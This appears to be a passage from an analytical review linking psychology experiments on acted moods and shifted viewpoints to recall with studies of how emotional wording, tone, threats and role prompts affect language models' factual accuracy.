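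In *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?*, Eich and Macaulay asked university students to act happy or sad while recounting positive, neutral and negative events from their own lives. Two days later, the students tried to recall the gist of these events while acting the same mood or the opposite one. Eich and Macaulay compared the results with those of an earlier study of real moods. Research on real moods includes *Mood dependent memory for events of the personal past* (1994), in which people in a pleasant or unpleasant mood came up with events in response to neutral nouns. In all three of its experiments, people were more likely to recall an event two or three days later if they were in the same mood as before.

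The actors remembered no more when their moods at learning and recall matched. Their acted moods did produce mood congruence, but of a qualitatively different kind from that of real moods, and Eich and Macaulay concluded that only authentic feelings produce mood-dependent memory. If so, pretended moods differ from real ones in more than strength, and effect sizes from induced moods are a poor guide to the effects of acting. But this conclusion rests on a comparison between separate studies, and no one was randomly assigned to feel or fake a mood. A lack of mood dependence also doesn't reliably indicate acting, since Bower and Mayer found none with strong moods under hypnosis.

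In *Mood and memory*, Perrig and Perrig (1988) told 26 psychology students in Basel to behave as if they were extremely happy or extremely sad, and played them 75 nouns: 25 pleasant ("champagne"), 25 unpleasant ("funeral") and 25 neutral ("shelf"). After 12 minutes of logic puzzles, the students wrote down every word they could remember. The congruence formula for word lists gives an effect of about 2.5 words.

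The whole effect came from the 14 students who, when asked afterwards what the experimenters expected, described mood congruence. Their effect was 5.3 words, compared with −0.7 for the other 12. Perrig and Perrig argue that people know what sad people think about and use this knowledge to organise the list. But the students answered the question about expectations after the memory test, so some may have worked out the hypothesis from the words they had just written. Only six students reported a real change of mood, and their recall followed much the same pattern as everyone else's.

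In a second experiment, 40 students had four minutes to study the same words. Half of them then switched to the opposite role for the memory test.

| Acted mood while learning | Acted mood at recall | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Happy | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Happy | Sad | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Sad | Happy | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Sad | Sad | 4.9 | 9.5 |

Keeping the same role did not significantly raise the total number of words recalled, so there was again no mood dependence. The role did change which words came back, and the table makes it possible to estimate when it did so. Let *L* be the congruence due to the mood acted while learning and *R* the congruence due to the mood acted at recall, and assume that the two simply add. Then

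- L + R = (10.2 − 5.7) − (4.9 − 9.5) = 9.1 words, from the groups that kept their role;
- R − L = (5.8 − 5.4) − (7.5 − 8.3) = 1.2 words, from the groups that switched.

This gives about 5 words for *R* and 4 for *L*, so acting at recall mattered at least as much as acting while learning. In Bower and Mayer's experiment with real moods, the mood at recall had no comparable effect on the kind of word people retained. Roles and feelings may differ in this way, although Perrig and Perrig had only ten people in each group and tested the happy and sad learners in separate sessions.

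### A burglar and a home buyer

The pattern in Basel resembles an older result that didn't involve moods. For *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) wrote a 373-word story about two boys who skip school and wander around a wealthy family's house. It mentions an unlocked side door and a coin collection, which would interest a burglar, and a leaking roof and a damp basement, which would interest a home buyer.

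Pichert and Anderson divided the story into 72 ideas and asked students to rate the importance of each one as a burglar, as a home buyer or from no particular viewpoint. The burglars' and buyers' rankings correlated at only 0.15. Other students then read the story from one of these viewpoints and wrote down what they remembered. The burglar ratings predicted the burglars' recall fairly well (a correlation of 0.57). The buyer ratings predicted the buyers' recall poorly (0.16), and the ratings from no viewpoint predicted it better (0.41). Some of the buyers admitted they hadn't kept the role in mind, and students may not know much about buying houses.

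These readers had their role from the start, so they may have paid attention to different things. In *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, Anderson and Pichert (1977) addressed this by changing the role after the reading. Thirty-nine students read the story as a burglar or a buyer, spent 12 minutes on a vocabulary test, and then wrote down all they could remember. A few minutes later, half switched to the other viewpoint, and everyone wrote the story out again.

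Anderson and Pichert scored the 15 ideas that mattered much more to burglars and the 13 that mattered much more to buyers. Students who switched viewpoints recalled 7.1 percentage points more of the ideas that had just become relevant, or about one extra idea per person. Those who kept their viewpoint recalled 2.9 points less of the ideas that were still irrelevant to it. *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia* (1978) found that people often remember more when they have more time, so the group that didn't switch is an essential control.

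The switch in viewpoint affected which details people retrieved. It couldn't have changed what they learned, because it came after everyone had read the story and recalled it once. The new details were true, and participants given the burglar's viewpoint had earlier left out the roof without claiming it was sound. Anderson and Pichert suggest that a viewpoint works as a retrieval plan, a set of headings under which to search memory. A burglar thinks about ways in, things to steal and the risk of getting caught, none of which brings a damp basement to mind. One student remembered the basement only after switching to the buyer's viewpoint and mentally checking the rooms for faults.

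The phrase "previously unrecallable" in the paper's title is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. An access effect would mean that participants assigned the burglar's viewpoint couldn't say what was wrong with the basement even when they were trying to answer correctly. Nobody asked them this before they switched viewpoints, and the question alone might have prompted them to remember.

*Effects of the Reader's Schema at Different Points in Time* (Anderson, Pichert and Shirey, 1979) gives a better estimate of the effect's size. In that study, 215 high school students recalled the story only once, either from the viewpoint they had read it from or from the other one.

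| | Relevant while reading | Irrelevant while reading |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant at recall | 51% recalled | 41% recalled |
| Irrelevant at recall | 43% recalled | 32% recalled |

The viewpoint at recall added 8 or 9 percentage points and the viewpoint while reading added 10 or 11, with no sign that either effect depended on the other.

### Did people hold back, or guess?

People assigned the burglar's viewpoint seem to have been unable to recall the leaking roof at first, rather than remembering it and not bothering to write it down. When Anderson and Pichert asked 12 students about this, nine insisted that they had written everything they could remember the first time. People can misjudge their own memory, so the other evidence that Anderson and colleagues cite is more persuasive. The effect survived when an experimenter paid people for complete and accurate recall, and when people had to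 recall the irrelevant details before the relevant ones.

Withholding may explain more of what people lost after switching viewpoints than of what they gained. In a second experiment by Anderson and Pichert, all 16 students changed viewpoint. Their recall rose 10 points for newly relevant ideas and fell 21 points for ideas relevant to the old viewpoint. A couple of students said they had left out things that no longer seemed important. An omission in a role is therefore weaker evidence about memory than a fact that appears for the first time.

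Guessing could explain some of the gains, since anyone can guess that a rich family owns jewellery. But it is a poor explanation for a detail such as the mother's absence every Thursday.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, used three stories and found the shift when people changed viewpoint straight away, but not when they changed it a week later. Anderson and colleagues reported an effect after two weeks in an experiment with 71 students, but their evidence for a lasting effect is thin. People who switched and people who didn't both ended up recalling 29 percent of the ideas that were irrelevant during reading. The groups differed in how far their recall had fallen, because those who didn't switch had happened to start higher (51 percent, against 41 percent).

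### Compliance and the simulator control

Demand characteristics are a risk in any experiment that tells people how to feel or whom to imitate. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne drew attention to how they can distort results. A student who spends ten minutes getting sad and then hears a list full of funerals and murders could easily guess the hypothesis.

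Orne's remedy came from research on hypnosis. Alongside the hypnotised participants, the experimenter recruits people who barely respond to hypnosis and asks them to pretend to be hypnotised. The hypnotist doesn't know who is pretending, and Orne (1971), in *The simulation of hypnosis*, notes that simulators can fool even highly trained hypnotists. The simulators should be just as eager to please as the hypnotised participants. Hypnosis and Suggestion (2014), a website on hypnosis research, explains that if only the hypnotised group does something, eagerness to please is an unlikely cause. If both groups behave alike, knowing what the experimenter wants is enough to produce the behaviour, but the hypnotised participants may still have arrived at it in another way.

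In mood research, whether simulators behaved like people who went through a real mood procedure has depended on how much the simulators knew about it. Perrig and Perrig review several such studies. Velten showed his simulators five of the 60 statements in his procedure and asked them to behave as they thought other people would after reading all of them. Those faking elation and those faking depression did not differ significantly on his measures, whereas the elation and depression groups that went through the full procedure differed on five of the seven. When Buchwald, Strack and Coyne repeated the study and gave simulators information equivalent to the real procedure, the simulators performed just like the people who had gone through it.

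Bower had two answers to the charge of compliance. Mood inductions produce tears and changes in heart rate, which suggests that the moods are real, and experimenters can mislead participants about the purpose of the study. Perrig and Perrig reply that a person can be truly sad and still remember sad words because the situation seems to call for them. They add that, by Bower's own account, misled participants did not give entirely consistent results.

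Snyder and White found better evidence by asking people how much time they had spent on various pleasant and unpleasant activities in the past week. People who had gone through an elation or depression procedure gave answers that matched their mood, but people who only expected to go through one did not. Mayer, McCormick and Strong also found that memory matched people's everyday moods, without any induction. Compliance therefore can't explain all mood-congruent memory, though people who know how sadness works can produce a good deal of it without being sad.

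### Predictions for a model in a role

A model told to act sad is in much the same position as the Basel students. Its training text includes a great deal about how sad people think and talk, and it doesn't need to feel anything to use that knowledge. The human results can't show whether models have moods, but they suggest tests. If the comparison is good, the following predictions should hold, and experiments could disprove any of them.

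- **A role changes which true facts appear in an open-ended answer.** Raters can score a list of facts for their importance to each role, as they did for the house story. The answers should then lean towards the facts that matter to the role. If two roles differ no more than repeated answers in one role do, the prediction fails.
- **A change of role brings out new facts.** When a model answers again in a different role, it should add more facts relevant to that role than it would on a second attempt in the old one. Equal gains would mean that only the extra attempt mattered.
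- **Omitted facts return when the user asks for them.** A model that plays a bitter ex-doctor and doesn't mention heart attacks should still answer correctly if the user keeps the role but asks for an accurate answer about them. If it does worse than it would without the role, there is an access effect, which the viewpoint experiments don't demonstrate.
- **Matching roles give no advantage.** Suppose a model reads some neutral facts while playing a sad character and later answers questions about them as either a sad or a happy one. Eich and Macaulay's result implies equal scores. This tests memory for facts in the conversation, not parametric knowledge.
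- **The effect depends on what the model knows about the role.** "Burglar" should shift the answers, while an invented job title with no description should do very little. A simulator control can apply the same idea to emotional framing: the user asks a calm question and tells the model to answer as it would if the user were terrified. That should shift the answer about as much as a terrified question does. If the terrified wording has a much larger effect, the model's explicit knowledge of how to respond to fear is not a sufficient explanation.

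## Emotional prompts and answers to factual questions

Most experiments on emotional prompts began as attempts to get better answers, and they use questions with one correct answer. With such questions, emotional framing can do little to change which facts a model brings up, so a lower score may be evidence of an access effect, but the score also falls if the model refuses, breaks the answer format, or replies to the emotion and ignores the question.

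### Emotional appeals as a way to raise scores

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a task prompt. They tested this technique, which they called EmotionPrompt, on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They reported relative improvements of 8% on a set of simpler tasks and 115% on a harder set. The table gives average scores for the six models with human-written task prompts.

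| | Plain prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler tasks (% correct) | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Harder tasks (0 = guessing, 100 = human expert) | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

On average, the emotional sentences had almost no effect. On the simpler tasks they added a third of a point, and GPT-4 lost nearly two points. The larger gains come from choosing the best sentence for each task after seeing the results, which produces a gain even if no sentence helps. The highest of 11 measurements that differ only by random error is, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean. Random error of about two points per measurement could therefore produce the whole gap between 51.98 and 55.24.

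The 115% appears to be the average of two gains from the best sentences: the 17% rise in the table's last row and a 213% rise, from 2.39 to 7.47 out of 100, for prompts that a program had written.

Some of the 11 sentences also contain instructions. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, ChatGPT answered truthfully 75% of the time after a plain prompt and 87% of the time after either "Are you sure?" or a longer sentence suggesting that it take another look. A request to check an answer may help without any emotion. An uninformative answer can still count as truthful because it contains no false claim. With the longer sentence, Vicuna, a small open model, reached 100% truthful answers, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to zero.

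Li and colleagues also suggest that phrases about the importance of the task made GPT-4 sound more certain. After an emotional appeal, one of its answers used firm words such as "completely", whereas the answer to the plain prompt used "generally".

### Politeness, insults and threats

Another popular claim is that rude prompts make answers more accurate. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It got 80.8% right with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a gap equal to two questions. When they repeated the 50-question test in February 2026, the scores were 82.2% and 82.6%.

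Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested how a prompt's tone affected three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) on 1,446 questions in six subjects. The very rude prompts opened with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Rudeness lowered the philosophy scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama by about three points, but extreme politeness also lowered GPT-4o mini's by two. Of the 54 comparisons between tones in single subjects, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Gemini had no significant effects. Rudeness may still lower scores slightly in general, since scores were lower with rude prompts in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included them, and Llama's score fell by 1.9 points across the three humanities subjects combined.

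Threats produced the largest drop for any one model. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, put 570 questions from 57 subjects to four models in seven tones and asked for only the letter of the answer. One threatening prompt read, "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with the same four models and a 570-question set built in the same way, but told the models to reason step by step and used new opening sentences of similar length across tones.

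| | Letter only, neutral | Letter only, threat | With reasoning, neutral | With reasoning, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.2% | 87.0% |

The effect of a threat changed sign for three of the four models. Most of the statistical tests in Dobariya and Kumar compare ten runs over the same questions, so they show whether a result repeats on those questions but not whether it would hold for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain under threat was significant by this method, but it amounted to seven or eight questions and became a loss in the second experiment.

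GPT-5-nano's fall of 11 points is too large to come from an unlucky choice of questions. The threats could have made it harder for the model to recall facts it had learned, and reasoning could have restored that recall. This is plausible because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts that models can't recall directly. Alternatively, the model might have refused to answer some of the threatening prompts, and a scoring program that looks for a letter would mark a refusal wrong. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that the model treated hostility as a possible attempt to get around its safety rules. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the second experiment changed both the wording of the threat and the instruction to reason.

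Tone had a clearer effect on response length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one, with no gain in accuracy. Here too, the openings differed in more than tone, because the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully, while the neutral one asked for a single letter.

### Six emotions on six benchmarks

Users express their own feelings more often than they insult or threaten the model, and these feelings seem to affect its answers less. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. The largest change was a rise from 91% to 93% correct with encouragement, while anger lowered the score by about a tenth of a percentage point. They ran no significance tests, and scores without any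 emotion varied more between conditions, from 89% to 93%, than any emotion changed them.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* They left each question unchanged but put a sentence of five to eight words before it, written by GPT-4o to express the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. An angry example is "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" They tested three open models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word.

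| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in accuracy with an emotional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | Less than half a point either way |
| MedQA | Medical knowledge, multiple choice | Very close to zero |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a short passage | Small |
| OpenBookQA | Common sense, multiple choice | Small, usually a loss |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | Occasional drops for particular emotions |
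| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | Largest spread, in both directions |

Only some of these tests bear on recall. BoolQ supplies a passage that contains the answer, and GSM8K mainly tests arithmetic. MedQA depends most on stored facts, and its scores barely moved. SocialIQA's questions concern people's feelings and intentions, so a user's emotion may look relevant to the answer. But an emotion that helped one model could hurt another, so no single emotion was best.

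A separate analysis of GSM8K included a fourth model, GPT-OSS, which had the largest drop from an emotional sentence before the question, 1.8 points for anger. Moving the sentence to the middle or end made little difference. Rewriting the question itself lowered accuracy for every model and every emotion, by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. An experimenter who rewrites each question in an angry style could easily mistake the effect of the rewriting for an effect of anger.

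Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of emotional wording on MedQA, using sentences such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Accuracy stayed close to the neutral score at all three levels. As the wording got stronger, accuracy fell slightly for some models and emotions and stayed flat or recovered for others.

They also checked whether the results depended on GPT-4o's theatrical style. Four graduate students wrote emotional sentences for 250 MedQA questions without help from AI, and Qwen3-14B answered the 219 questions that had a usable reference answer. For one question, the students' angry sentence was "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", while GPT-4o's was "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" Scores were similar with the students' and GPT-4o's sentences, and neither had a consistent advantage. But each question is worth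 almost half a percentage point, so the test could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

### What an average can hide

An average close to zero doesn't mean that every answer stayed the same. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a fearful sentence. Fear turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 38 wrong answers into right ones. Then

- the change in accuracy is (38 − 40)/1,000 = −0.2 percentage points;
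- the share of questions whose result changed is (38 + 40)/1,000 = 7.8%.

A user who asks one of the 40 questions gets a wrong answer because of the fear prompt, even though the benchmark score has hardly changed. But the change may have nothing to do with emotion, since any extra sentence might change a model's answer when it is almost evenly split between two.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a pattern in these changes. They ran a model on a benchmark's training questions under all six emotions and recorded which emotions led to a correct answer. They used these records to train a small network, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion from the text of a question. On new questions from all five benchmarks they tried, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, and often better. On several benchmarks, it removed a loss that the fixed emotions had caused.

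This result suggests that emotions affect some questions predictably, but chance can produce a similar result. Suppose 50 questions out of 1,000 are toss-ups, on which each emotional sentence gives a 50% chance of a right answer. Using the same emotion throughout gets about 25 of them right. Someone who sees all six answers to each question and then picks an emotion that worked gets 50 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or about 49. That is an apparent gain of 2.4 percentage points over the 1,000 questions, even though emotion had no systematic effect.

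EmotionRL avoids this problem because it has to choose an emotion before it sees the answer to a new question, so luck on the training questions wouldn't help it. A repeatable gain would therefore have to come from a real pattern, but the pattern could be simple. If disgust usually lowers accuracy and happiness doesn't, a network that always chooses happiness will beat the average of the six emotions. A stricter test would compare EmotionRL with the single emotion that did best on the training questions. Having the network choose among six unemotional sentences would show whether emotion matters or whether any variation in the prompt would work as well. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and on a test of 1,000 questions, a gain of one percentage point is only ten questions.

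### EMOFACT

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) built EMOFACT, a benchmark to test whether models stay accurate when a user is emotional. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing datasets and wrote sad, angry, happy and desperate sentences to go with them. They placed each emotion once before and once after each question, which produced 13,312 emotional versions. Some of the desperate sentences add time pressure, such as "Deadline in 30 minutes. I need this now."

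They tested two models with about eight billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, along with two fine-tuned versions of each. The table gives results for the two original models, averaged over all eight emotional versions of the prompts.

| Test | Questions | Llama, plain | Llama, emotional | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 200 | 69% | 65% | 49% | 45% |
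| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 200 | 72% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| MedQA (medical, multiple choice) | 200 | 61% | 65% | 70% | 67% |
| Medical-o1 (medical, open answers) | 100 | 43% | 29% | 51% | 45% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 200 | 44% | 55% | 83% | 77% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 100 | 36% | 47% | 62% | 71% |

TriviaQA comes closest to testing plain recall of facts, because the model has to produce an answer without a list of options. Overall scores on it fell by between one and five points in all six versions of the models, and no emotion improved them.

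The effective sample is smaller than 13,312, because a model that can't answer a question about an obscure battle probably can't answer any of its eight emotional versions either. The precision therefore depends mostly on the number of original questions. With 200 questions and a score of 69%, the standard error is about 3.3 points. Comparing the same questions with and without emotion reduces the error, by an amount that depends on how many answers change. Llama's four-point loss could well be real, but the one-point falls in the two fine-tuned DeepSeek versions are weak evidence of an effect. The agreement between all six model versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from only two models and answered the same 200 questions.

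Scoring may explain part of the loss. Shi and colleagues grade TriviaQA answers by matching them with a reference answer, and they note that a paraphrase can count as wrong even if its meaning is close. An emotional framing that makes a model reword its answers would lower the score without affecting recall.

The arithmetic results are another reason for caution. Llama gained 11 points when users added an emotional sentence, and all four emotions helped by a similar amount. Sadness and happiness seem unlikely to both make a model better at arithmetic, so the extra text may simply have changed how the model approached the task. The study compared prompts with an emotional sentence to prompts without one, so it can't separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the added text.

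The models are also small, and Shi and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for larger open models or leading commercial ones.

### A missing answer that looks like lost knowledge

The most alarming result in EMOFACT is the fall from 43% to 29% on open medical questions. Shi and colleagues report that Llama sometimes directed users to crisis-support services instead of answering the medical question, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that emotional prompts cut off a third of the model's medical knowledge.

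The effect of moving the emotional sentence supports this explanation. Llama scored 42% when the sentence came before the question, almost the same as without it, and 17% when it came after. One of the desperate sentences describes the user as "drowning in despair with no way to break free". If the prompt ends with those words, referring the user to a crisis service is reasonable, and perhaps better than giving a diagnosis, but a grader looking for the diagnosis will mark it wrong.

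The accuracy of a model that sometimes doesn't answer is the product of two quantities:

P(correct) = P(answers the question) × P(correct, given that it answers)

If emotion left the model's medical knowledge alone, it would still be right about 43% of the time whenever it answered. A score of 17% would then mean that it answered about 40% of the questions and diverted the other 60%, since 0.40 × 0.43 ≈ 0.17. Shi and colleagues say only that it "sometimes" did this, so diversion may not account for the whole loss. A count of the diverted questions, and a separate score for the rest, would show how much is left over. (Even then, the diverted questions might have been harder or easier than the others.)

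Multiple-choice questions offer a rough check. Llama's score on MedQA rose from 61% to 65% with emotional sentences, and to 64% when they came last. The two tests contain different questions, and a list of options can help a model recognise an answer it couldn't produce unaided. Still, a general loss of medical knowledge should have lowered both scores. Open answers leave room to talk about something else, and this seems a simpler explanation for the larger effect on them than Forgas's affect infusion model, which would also predict it.

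DeepSeek's score on the open questions fell by only six points. With 100 questions, a drop that small could be due to a small access effect, a few diverted answers or chance.

The rise in honesty scores may have a similar cause. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and one item asks for a persuasive article claiming that the Moon landings were a hoax. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion puts the model into a more careful mode, in which it prioritizes honest help. But a model would also avoid the lie if it comforted a desperate user instead of writing the article. As with the medical questions, Llama's honesty score barely moved when the emotional sentence came first (36% to 35%) but rose from 36% to 60% when it came last.

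Desperate sentences caused both the largest fall in medical accuracy and the largest rise in honesty, as expected if diversion explains both changes. Angry sentences fit this explanation less well, because they lowered Llama's medical accuracy by 17 points but left its honesty score unchanged. The two results therefore can't have exactly the same explanation.

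## Role prompts, described users and factual accuracy

A prompt can assign the model a role ("You are a mathematician") or describe the user ("I'm an orthodontist"). Either can change the model's score on a factual test, even though the correct answers stay the same. Whether a lower score is a fault depends on whether anyone asked for the role and on what the role implies.

### Expert roles

Advice on writing prompts often recommends telling the model it is an expert. If a model is a mixture of speakers, an expert role might help by giving more weight to the reliable ones, but there may be little room for improvement. In the earlier example with one reliable and one unreliable speaker, a plain question already gives the reliable speaker 95% of the weight, so a perfect expert prompt would raise accuracy only from 87% to 90%.

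An early large test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), found that no role led to significantly higher accuracy than asking the question alone. The study gave nine open models 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and most of the rest relationships such as "mother" or "friend". The models answered 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to physics. Most roles made no difference, and a few lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" for the model Mistral.

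Zheng and colleagues also picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, which raised accuracy significantly. But methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than choosing at random. Chance could produce this pattern, and it could do the same when someone picks the best of six emotional sentences for each question.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that role prompts lowered accuracy on MMLU. They tested eight expert roles and four behavioural ones, such as "critic" and "safety monitor", each written at lengths of roughly 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician", and the longest described someone who double-checks every operation and watches for sign errors. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with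 the longest.

These three figures seem to describe one model, Qwen2.5-7B, because only its baseline in the detailed results is close to 71.6%. Hu and colleagues tested six models and give detailed results for five, all with seven or eight billion weights. The two whose names begin with R1 had extra training on the step-by-step reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A *system prompt* is text that a developer puts before the conversation, and four of the five models have a default one.

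| MMLU accuracy | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Role chosen for the subject | Average of all 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | (no default) | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Roles lowered accuracy in every model, but a real expert role didn't always do so. Qwen2.5-7B scored the same with and without a matching expert role on science questions (68.3%) and humanities questions (63.6%). Its accuracy fell in social sciences (82.7% to 78.1%) and in a mixed category (76.4% to 70.7%). Hu and colleagues had no matching expert role for either of these, so they used the role of a helpful assistant. These results conflict with their statement that expert roles did worse in all four subject areas.

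Llama's result is stranger. With the helpful-assistant role, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% in social sciences, below the 25% expected from random guessing, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% in the mixed category. A general loss of recall should have affected both more evenly. A score below chance can occur when a model chooses the same letter almost every time. The scoring method would allow this because it takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. It also rules out refusals and badly formatted answers as causes of the drop.

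In another broad test, expert roles did better. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion weights on 27 tasks, including factual questions, logic puzzles and mathematics. Each role was a single line, such as "You are an expert in history". Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when its role named a fairly specific field, and got worse on none. When the field was very narrow, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

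The most specific roles may have helped by giving hints. Another model wrote them after reading each question, so a question about the ancient Aegean might come with "You are an expert in Minoan civilization", which names a topic the question may only imply. In a regression over all models and tasks, only the specific experts brought significant gains, not broad ones such as "an expert in history".

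### Why the results on experts disagree

Prompt length explains only part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues found that the shortest roles lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and the longest by a further 1.7. Zheng and colleagues also used short roles, as did Luz de Araujo and colleagues, but neither group found a general loss of accuracy.

The choice of model explains some of the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 points with a role chosen for the subject and Mistral-7B lost 1.4. But Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions and found it insensitive to all 162 roles, with a sample large enough that a drop of 3.6 points should have been visible. The same model therefore gave different results on the same test, and the likely causes are the wording of the roles and the details of prompting and scoring.

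The effect of a role also depends on the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert roles tended to help, or at least do no harm, on history questions, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering. The roles also tended to help on a test that gives the model a passage with a false answer and counts that answer as correct. A model scores higher on that test by ignoring what it knows, so a gain there isn't better recall.

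### Does following a role compete with recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role prompt puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall, which would be an access effect. As evidence, they point out that longer roles reduced accuracy more and that models with more training on system prompts lost more accuracy. Llama, which they rank highest for such training, lost far more than Mistral, which has no default system prompt. However, the two R1 models don't fit this pattern, since the one built on Llama lost 2.6 points and the one built on Qwen lost 18.

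The table also shows that deleting the default system prompt lowered accuracy in all four models that have one, by between 0.4 and 4.4 points. If instructions competed with recall, deleting the prompt should have freed some capacity and raised accuracy. Perhaps models do best with the kind of prompt most common in their training, which would also explain why long and unusual roles lower accuracy more.

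Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested expert roles and irrelevant details in lines of about the same short length. The irrelevant details were 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favourite colours. In a regression, specific expert roles raised scores on average and irrelevant details lowered them. Since both kinds of line give a model about as much to follow, competition for capacity can't be the whole explanation.

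The headline result for names and colours needs some care. For each task *T*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues compute

robustness = min over *p* of [accuracy(*p*, *T*) − accuracy(no role, *T*)]

where *p* runs over the 12 names or the six colours. This measure was significantly different from zero in 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the worst drops came close to 30 percentage points. But it always picks the most harmful name or colour, which exaggerates the harm just as picking the best of 11 emotional sentences exaggerated their benefit. The regression avoids this problem because it uses all the names and colours, and it still found a significant drop.

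They then tried to fix the problem with more instructions, including one not to let irrelevant attributes affect reasoning or knowledge. Models with 70 billion parameters or more became less sensitive to names and colours, and expert roles did not harm them. Smaller models generally did worse. Extra instructions may therefore hinder small models. Hu and colleagues, who tested only small models, proposed a stronger version of this explanation. A direct test would compare a 150-token role with 150 tokens of neutral text and 150 tokens of instructions about something else.

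A role can make open-ended answers worse by changing how the model writes. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. When given the role of a mathematician, it started a wordier solution and miscounted the outcomes. Over ten mathematics questions graded by another model, the role lowered Mistral's score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10. When Mistral graded the answers itself, one at a time, it scored the mathematician's higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a preference for longer, more elaborate answers, even wrong ones.

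### When a wrong answer is a correct performance

Unlike an expert role, many roles don't call for true answers. *Character-LLM* (2023) gives the example of someone asking an ancient Roman how to write Python code. A model playing the Roman should act baffled, and if it starts programming, it has made a mistake that the paper calls character hallucination. To prevent this, the researchers trained models on scenes in which a questioner presses a character about things they couldn't know. A small number of these scenes was enough for the models to feign ignorance on new questions too.

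*TimeChara* (2024) limits what a character should know to a particular moment in a story. A model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school shouldn't know the answer to "Who is your wife?", but one playing him on Halloween of his second year should know who Dobby is. Knowing too much and knowing too little both count as errors, and the correct answer to a question can be "I don't really know what you're talking about".

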